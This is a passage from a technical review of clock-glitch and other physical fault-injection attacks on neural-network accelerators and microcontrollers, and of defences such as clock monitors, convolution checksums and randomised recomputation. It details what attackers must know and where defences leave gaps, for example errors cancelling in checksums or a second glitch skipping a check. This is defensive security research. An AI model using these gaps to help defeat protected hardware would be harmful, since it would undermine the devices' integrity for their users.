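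### Competing claims to be first

Several of these papers claim to be the first of their kind, but most of the claims hold only under a narrow definition. *DeepLaser*'s claim to the first practical attack seems sound. It also inverted a sigmoid, using a laser to skip the sign change on an 8-bit chip. Lee and colleagues achieved the same inversion with a clock glitch and applied it to the output layer. The softmax attack was a real advance because the laser had produced only invalid values or no output.

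Gaine and colleagues claim to be the first to test both electromagnetic and laser faults on networks running on a Cortex-M4. This may well be true, but theirs was not the first physical attack on networks on 32-bit microcontrollers, because Hommes and colleagues list 2021 laser attacks on the similar Cortex-M3.

Ordoñez and Yang claim the first controlled fault attack on a black-box network, but two years earlier Fukuda and colleagues had forced predictions to class 0 with an attack that also does not depend on the network's weights. The claim to be first is stronger if "controlled" means that the attacker can choose among many groups of classes.

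Malik and colleagues claim the first targeted misclassification of a convolutional network on an FPGA and describe the results of earlier attacks as random. This claim can hold only if "targeted" means suppressing a single class, because in the attack on the DPU, also on an FPGA, up to 93 per cent of the predictions of three convolutional networks fell within a selected group. Hommes and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the attacker to force a class of their choice, and count neither attack as fully targeted. By that definition, none of these clock-glitch attacks was targeted, since with softmax the attacker could force only class 0, and with the sigmoid only the opposite class.

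### What the attacker must know

None of the attacks on the output stage requires the network's weights, but each requires other information. Ordoñez and Yang's attack needs the same starting signal and constant running time as the offset sweep, and the attacker must also know the order of the classes.

To skip a chosen class in argmax, the attacker must know when the hardware compares that class's score. If each comparison takes one clock cycle, the glitch must hit that exact cycle. By contrast, the DPU works on one group of ResNet50's classes for about 300 cycles of its DSP clock.

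For the softmax and sigmoid attacks, the attacker must record a reference power trace and find the right instruction in the compiled program. Lee and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, although their attack does not use the weights.

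## Defences and what they cover

A defence can act on the clock, the arithmetic, the convolution, the trained network or the final output. Where it acts largely determines what it covers. For example, a clock monitor protects every layer, while a check on the class scores protects only the last steps. Many defences only detect a fault, and the device then has to discard the result and run the inference again. An attacker who keeps glitching can therefore still prevent the device from giving answers.

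### Clock sources and glitch detectors

A chip that generates its own clock has no clock pin for an attacker to drive, and this protection takes no computing time. Developers of small devices may have few alternatives, since *TinyML Security* (2024), a review of machine learning on such devices, finds that they can do little against fault injection beyond choosing a robust microcontroller. But attackers have disturbed chips through a phase-locked loop and synchronized an internal oscillator through the power supply. An internal clock also gives no protection against voltage drops or electromagnetic pulses. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) describes this as a general limit of physical protections, each of which counters one method of injecting faults.

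Glitch detectors raise an alarm when a clock edge comes at the wrong time. The monitor built by He and colleagues contains a delay line, a chain of gates that it tunes until a signal takes as long to pass through as the clock normally stays high. At every falling edge, the monitor checks whether the clock was high for too short or too long, and if so, it raises the alarm within the same cycle. Because real clocks vary slightly, the monitor tolerates deviations within an adjustable window.

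The same circuit also detects voltage glitches. When the supply voltage drops, the delay line slows down with the rest of the logic, so a normal clock pulse looks too short.

On a 65-nanometre test chip, one monitor occupied 30 by 50 micrometres and used between 0.2 and 1.12 milliwatts. It worked at clock frequencies from 2 MHz to 1.26 GHz. A single monitor measures only the high part of each clock cycle, so it detects nine of the twelve glitch waveforms. With a second monitor for the low part, the pair detects all twelve.

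He et al. tested a pair of monitors with real glitches of 500 picoseconds on a 250 MHz clock. With an acceptance window of 400 picoseconds or less, the pair detected every type of glitch. At 500 picoseconds or more, it missed phase shifts and duty-cycle changes but still detected added pulses and skipped cycles. A narrower window detects more glitches but is more likely to cause false alarms on a noisy device.

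Ordoñez and Yang's attack on the KV260 shifted the clock by exactly 500 picoseconds, so a monitor would need a window narrower than 500 picoseconds to detect it. The monitor would also have to track the DSP slices' clock, because the control unit apparently kept its regular clock throughout the attack.

The monitor has two smaller gaps. It cannot detect glitches during the 7 to 26 clock cycles it needs to tune itself after a reset. It also keeps adjusting to slow drift so that ordinary warming does not trigger an alarm. In principle, an attacker could exploit this by speeding up the clock very gradually.

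He et al. mention another detector that samples the clock many times per cycle. It recognises every waveform, but it is large, uses a lot of power and restricts the clock frequency. A replica circuit imitates the chip's critical path and detects when that path has become too slow, but most need individual calibration after manufacture.

Gambra and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise glitches in a recording of a microcontroller's clock signal. It was 99.2 per cent accurate in distinguishing normal operation, glitches, and glitches that restarted the chip, and it raised no false alarms on normal traces. However, the recordings contained only voltage glitches, and the network did not run in real time. To balance the data, the team removed many glitches of intermediate strength, which probably made the three classes easier to separate.

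Detectors can also be attacked. Gambra and colleagues cite work by Askeland and others in which fast clock glitches succeeded against systems with circuits that detect timing violations.

### Detecting late signals in the arithmetic

A circuit can also look for signals that reach their registers too late because of an early clock edge. A technique called Razor adds a detector, which can be as small as three transistors, to the registers on critical paths. The detector checks whether the register's input still changes shortly after the clock edge. If it does, the captured value was probably wrong.

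The detector cannot distinguish a late signal from an early one that belongs to the next cycle, so designers add delays to the fast paths to keep new signals from arriving during the detection window. For small variations in voltage or temperature, the window can be short and the added delays are small, but a deliberate glitch requires a much longer window.

In the first section's example, the register and the logic together took 1.7 ns to deliver a new value. If the clock edge comes after 1.5 ns, the value arrives 0.2 ns late, and a watching period slightly longer than that is enough to detect it. If two edges are only 0.5 ns apart, as can happen when the clock on the KV260 switches back, the value arrives 1.2 ns late. Every fast path would then need to take more than 1.2 ns, almost as long as the slowest one. He et al. conclude that Razor's overhead becomes significant when it has to detect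 intentional glitches.

Other designs add a shadow register, which captures the same signal slightly later than the main register does. If the two values differ, the signal was late, and the shadow register may hold the correct value. In the same example, a shadow register that captures only 0.1 ns later would still miss the new value, which arrives at 1.7 ns. Both registers could then hold the same wrong value, and the comparison would find no error.

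According to NTU Singapore's *Fault-Tolerant Technique for Deep Learning Accelerator Design*, existing designs with shadow registers also lose speed and use more power when they correct errors, because they have to stop the accelerator and empty the multiply-accumulate (MAC) pipeline. NTU offers a circuit that corrects wrong MAC results without stopping the pipeline or feeding in the data again. Its inventor, Chip-Hong Chang, also worked on the 2020 clock-glitch attack on convolutional layers.

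On an FPGA prototype, the technique achieved 12.2 to 47.6 per cent higher "error-resiliency" than existing methods at the same rate of injected faults. NTU Singapore lists clock glitching among the attacks the technique withstands, but its description is an offer to license the technology. The description does not define "error-resiliency", give the extra circuit area, or state how late a signal can be before correction fails.

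### Running a convolution twice

The most general way to check a convolution is to compute it twice and compare the results, which adds an overhead of 100 per cent. Correcting an error by majority vote requires a third run, which raises the overhead to 200 per cent.

Duplication is less reliable against deliberate glitches than against random faults. If two copies of the hardware share a clock, the same early clock edge reaches both while they process the same numbers. If one circuit runs the calculation twice, an attacker can glitch both runs at the same point. Chamberlin and colleagues found that timing errors in their small array were highly repeatable, so in either case both results could contain the same error.

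### A checksum for the convolution

A convolutional layer is linear until its rescaling and activation steps, which permits a much cheaper check. If several kernels process the same input, the sum of their outputs equals the output of a single kernel whose weights are the sums of theirs. Leaving out the biases, this gives

$$\sum_{o} y_o(i,j) = \sum_{c,u,v}\Big(\sum_{o} w_{o,c}(u,v)\Big)\, x_c(i+u,\,j+v)$$

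The weights do not change after training, so the developer can compute the summed kernel in advance.

In this example, the 3 × 3 input has the rows (1, 2, 0), (3, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 4). Kernel A has the rows (1, 0) and (2, −1), and kernel B has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 3). Adding the two kernels weight by weight gives the checksum kernel, which has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2).

| Position | Kernel A | Kernel B | A + B | Checksum kernel |
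|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Upper right | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Lower left | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Lower right | −1 | 13 | 12 | 12 |

If a glitch changes kernel B's result at the upper right from 5 to 69, the outputs there add up to 71, but the checksum kernel still gives 7. The device therefore detects an error at this position but cannot identify which kernel is affected.

A second version also sums the inputs, so that a single comparison checks the entire layer. In this example, the upper-left weight of each kernel is multiplied by the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1 as the kernel moves across the image, and these inputs add up to 7. The sums for the other three weights are 5, 5 and 8. Multiplying the four sums by the checksum kernel gives 7 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 33, which matches the total of all eight outputs. After the fault, the outputs add up to 97 instead of 33.

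For the first section's layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, this version adds 576 multiplications and about 2 million additions to the convolution's 116 million MACs.

### What the checksum costs

Hari, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques*, examined both versions on Nvidia graphics processors. The version that sums kernels and inputs made the convolutions take 6 to 23 per cent longer, although it added less than 1 per cent more arithmetic operations. Most of the extra time went into reading the large feature maps from memory. These figures are partly estimates, because the team could not modify Nvidia's closed software library and instead timed the checksum work separately, then added the result to the normal running time.

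The version with only a checksum kernel can be slower, because the software works most efficiently when the number of kernels is a multiple of eight. The team had to add eight kernels per layer, four for the checksum and four filled with zeros. On VGG16, the larger convolutions took 42 per cent longer. In networks from which other researchers had already removed less useful kernels, the increase fell to 10 or 2 per cent.

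*FT-CNN* (2020) reports a lower overhead of 4 to 8 per cent for its own checksum schemes, both with and without injected errors. These measurements do not transfer directly to a DPU or a microcontroller, where the relative speeds of memory access and arithmetic are different.

### Where the checksum fails

The equality holds only for the exact sums, before the hardware rescales and clips them. With a divisor of 128, sums of 50 and 40 both round to 0, but their total of 90 rounds to 1. The outputs and the checksum then disagree although no fault has occurred. ReLU causes the same problem. At the lower-right position in the example, it changes −1 to 0, so the outputs add up to 13 instead of 12.

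The device must therefore check the sums before these steps. This is inconvenient because inference software usually combines convolution, rescaling and activation to avoid storing the larger intermediate numbers. On an accelerator such as the DPU, the exact sums exist only inside the circuit, so checking them would require modifying the design.

A check at this point also misses faults in the later steps. Hari and colleagues suggest duplicating the activation and pooling layers, which account for less than 1.4 per cent of the computation in two common versions of ResNet.

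Checksums of 8-bit numbers need more than 8 bits. The sum of 64 weights can take 14 bits, and a total over a whole layer may need a 64-bit number to avoid overflow. In floating-point networks, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, so checksum comparisons need a tolerance. This lets small errors through and can still cause false alarms.

Several errors can also cancel each other. According to *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021), comparing the checksum with the sum of the outputs can detect a single fault. But one early edge on the largest DPU can corrupt 16 kernels at eight positions. If one sum is 65,536 too high and another is 65,536 too low, the total is still correct. Such cancellation is more plausible for timing errors than for arbitrary ones, because late bits tend to produce errors of certain sizes.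 The checksum kernel alone gives better protection here than a single checksum for the layer, because the errors would have to cancel at every affected position rather than only in the overall total.

Some checksum schemes can also correct an error, but only if a row or column of the output contains no more than one. A clock glitch on an accelerator often causes more errors than this, so recomputing the layer is safer.

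Hari and colleagues tested detection by flipping single bits and by exposing graphics processors to particle beams. The version with both sums caught every error that corrupted the output. The version with only a checksum kernel missed errors in the stored inputs, as expected, because it uses the same faulty inputs on both sides of the comparison. All the inputs and weights were initially 1, so these tests provide little evidence about errors that depend on the data. The version with both sums derives from a 2018 design by Marty and others, which used the checksum to find wrong convolutions on a deliberately overclocked accelerator, under conditions closer to those of a glitch.

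### Bounded activations and retraining

A network can also limit the damage from undetected errors. Bounded activation functions cap each value near its normal maximum. If correct values in a channel never exceed 40, a cap at 40 reduces a faulty 127 to 40. When the correct value is 9, the error falls from 118 to 31. Applying the cap is simple, but the developer first has to find suitable limits with test images or an optimization procedure.

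The cap does nothing when a fault lowers a value to zero or produces a wrong value within the normal range, as some timing errors did in *CREATE*'s simulations. Quantized networks may also benefit less from it, because 8-bit storage already limits every value to 127. Ordoñez and Yang consider bounded activations effective for faults in convolutional layers but not for those in the final fully connected layer.

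Another approach trains the network to tolerate its hardware's errors. *Resilient neural network training for accelerators with computing errors* describes retraining a network using results from the faulty accelerator. The accelerator computes the layers, errors included, and an ordinary processor adjusts the weights. The last fully connected layer had the largest share of serious errors, so the researchers moved it to the processor permanently.

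On three older image classifiers, this improved top-1 accuracy by an average of 20.7 per cent at the highest error rates the team considered acceptable. Moving the last layer increased the running time by less than 2 per cent.

The experiments used random bit errors, and even the highest acceptable rates were only 1 to 5 in 10 million bits, depending on the network. At 5 in 10 million, a feature map with 200,704 values of 8 bits would contain less than one wrong bit on average, whereas a single clock glitch on a DPU could corrupt 128 neighbouring values. Xu and colleagues also note that the improvement applies to the specific error pattern used in training. The method suits the stable errors caused by a low supply voltage, but an attacker can time each glitch differently.

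### Randomised recomputation on small devices

On a microcontroller, a program can repeat a calculation with different numbers that should lead to the same answer. To compute $ab + c$, it picks a random $r$ and uses

$$ab + c = \big((a+r)\,b + c\big) - r\,b$$

One defence calculates $ab + c$ twice and compares the answers. Each time, the program adds a different random number $r$ to $a$, then subtracts $rb$ from the result. With $a = 3$, $b = 2$ and $c = 5$, the correct answer is 11. For $r = 4$, the program calculates 19 − 8 = 11, and for $r = 10$ it calculates 31 − 20 = 11. If a glitch turns 19 into 83, the first answer becomes 75, and the comparison reveals the fault. Because the two calculations use different numbers, two identical glitches are less likely to cause matching errors than if the program simply repeated the same calculation.

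The method comes from cryptography, and Hommes and colleagues applied it to two of the operations they had attacked on a Cortex-M4. They protected the routine that copies input pixels and fired 500 electromagnetic pulses at it, using a setting known to cause faults. The program detected a fault in 21.4 per cent of the attempts, and none of the pulses produced a wrong pixel that went undetected.

Protecting the convolution itself adds much more overhead. Each SMLAD multiply-and-add instruction becomes ten instructions, and the number of registers rises from four to eight. Because this instruction performs much of the computation in a convolution, inference would become roughly ten times slower. Hommes and colleagues mention a 2026 paper by Etim and others that extends randomised recomputation to entire convolutions. In the simplest version, each of the two randomised calculations would need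 two convolutions, so the layer would take about four times as long.

The method assumes that a fault affects only one of the two calculations. In a simulation of the protected SMLAD, Hommes and colleagues found eight pairs of instructions that an attacker could skip to get a wrong result past the check. For the copying routine, an attacker would have to send two pulses within 400 ns of each other, but the team's equipment needed at least 800 ns to regain full strength. Clock glitches may not have this limit, since Liu, Chang and colleagues glitched as many as one clock cycle in ten.

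### Permuted and selective recomputation of the class scores

Ordoñez and Yang designed a defence against their own attack on the final fully connected layer. The defence changes the order in which the DPU computes the groups of class scores, then recomputes groups that look suspicious.

With $g$ groups, the $i$-th one to be computed is

$$\text{group}(i) = (a + i\,s) \bmod g$$

where $a$ is a random starting point and $s$ is a step size that shares no factor with $g$. With eight groups, $a = 6$ and $s = 5$, the order is 6, 3, 0, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1. An attacker who does not know $a$ and $s$ can still hit the layer but cannot tell which classes the DPU is computing at that moment. In tests with about 300 images and real clock glitches, the share of predictions in the attacker's chosen range fell from between 67 and 90 per cent to between 1.1 and 1.3 per cent. This is about the rate expected by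 chance with 63 groups.

Changing the order prevents the attacker from choosing the class, but the prediction may still be wrong. When a glitch in this layer changes the label, it usually does so by producing a high score, so the second part of the defence checks for high scores. If any score in a group reaches a threshold (112 for ResNet-50), the device recomputes that group after a random delay. If the two results for a class differ, it keeps the one closer to zero.

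The table shows the accuracy with one glitch per inference on about 4,000 images, including those that the network normally misclassifies.

| Network | Normal accuracy | Glitch, no defence | Glitch, with defence | Share of normal accuracy | Groups recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.7% | 11.2% | 74.1% | 95.4% | 1.51% |
| InceptionV3 | 92.0% | 19.1% | 85.8% | 93.3% | 1.61% |
| MobileNetV3 | 78.6% | 30.4% | 71.2% | 90.5% | 1.45% |

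The last column, which the team reports as the runtime overhead, measures only the extra work in the final layer. With 63 groups, 1.5 per cent is about one extra group per image. The last layer of ResNet50 takes 0.44 per cent of the inference time, so the recomputation itself would add less than 0.01 per cent to the total. In the experiment, however, software on the board's processor controlled the order and inspected the scores, so the time and circuit area of a complete hardware version may be different.

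The selective defence caught 90 to 93 per cent of the faults that changed a prediction. Computing the entire layer three times recovered all of the lost accuracy but added 200 per cent overhead for that layer. The selective defence misses a wrong prediction if the faulty score stays below the threshold. It also assumes that the attacker does not glitch the entire layer.

The published algorithm also cannot recompute the last group, because it schedules each recomputation for a later step in the same pass through the groups. A glitch at the end of the layer would therefore corrupt that group permanently. The attacker would not know which classes the group contains, but could still cause a random misclassification.

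### Checks on softmax and sigmoid

Lee and colleagues protected the softmax function against an early loop exit. Their program counts the passes through each loop and stops if any count is lower than the number of classes. It also checks that the final probabilities add up to 1.

The second check works only if the program recalculates the exponentials before dividing them by their sum. With scores of 1, 6 and 3, an exit after the first class leaves a sum of 2.72. The unprotected program would then produce 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1 and pass the check. Recalculating the exponentials and dividing them by 2.72 gives 1, 148.4 and 7.4, which add up to 156.8 and fail it. The published code requires a total of exactly 1, although a small tolerance would normally be safer because of floating-point rounding.

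To protect a sigmoid, the program calculates the original score from the probability, using $x = \log(y/(1-y))$. If the glitch inverted a probability of 0.95 to 0.05, the result would be about −3 instead of 3.

Lee and colleagues repeated their real clock-glitch attacks on the protected functions. With softmax, the program detected 9,256 of 10,000 faults. Of the remaining 744 images, 719 received the correct label and 25 received a wrong one. They attribute these 25 to the network's ordinary mistakes, which is plausible because the network normally misclassifies 4.12 per cent of images, or about 31 in 744. With the sigmoid, the program detected every fault.

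Both functions took almost 89 per cent longer, but they account for only a tiny part of inference time. An attacker might use a second glitch to skip the check itself. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* describes the same problem in cryptographic software, where attackers bypassed a well-known check on digital signatures.

### Why output checks miss faults in convolutional layers

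Checks at the output can detect errors in how the last steps process their inputs, but not errors in the inputs themselves. If a glitch in a convolutional layer changes the final scores from 1, 6 and 3 to 7, 6 and 3, the softmax loops still run the full number of times and the probabilities still add up to 1, so the checks pass and the program accepts the wrong class.

Recomputing the fully connected layer has the same limit. Every run uses the same corrupted feature map and produces the same wrong scores, so even three complete runs would match. Changing the order of the classes does not help either, because the error is already in the data before the layer runs.

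To catch such an error, a defence has to monitor the clock or check the convolution. The table compares how researchers tested the main defences.

| Defence | Tested with | Part tested |
|---|---|---|
| Timing monitor, He and colleagues | Real clock glitches | The clock of a test chip |
| Clock-trace classifier, Gambra and colleagues | Real voltage glitches | Recordings from a microcontroller |
| Real-time MAC correction, NTU Singapore | Injected faults, type not specified | FPGA prototype |
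| Convolution checksum, Hari and colleagues | Bit flips and particle beams | Convolutions on graphics processors |
| Retraining, Xu and colleagues | Random bit errors | Three image classifiers |
| Randomised recomputation, Hommes and colleagues | Electromagnetic pulses for copying, simulation for SMLAD | Routines on a microcontroller |
| Permuted, selective recomputation, Ordoñez and Yang | Real clock glitches | Final fully connected layer on a DPU |
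| Loop and output checks, Lee and colleagues | Real clock glitches | Softmax and sigmoid on a microcontroller |

Three of these defences have been tested against real clock glitches, but none of them on a convolutional layer. The timing monitor should protect one, since it works regardless of what the chip is computing, but He and colleagues did not run a neural network on their test chip. The checksum does check the convolution, but nobody in this group has measured how often the many simultaneous errors from an early clock edge would cancel out and go undetected.
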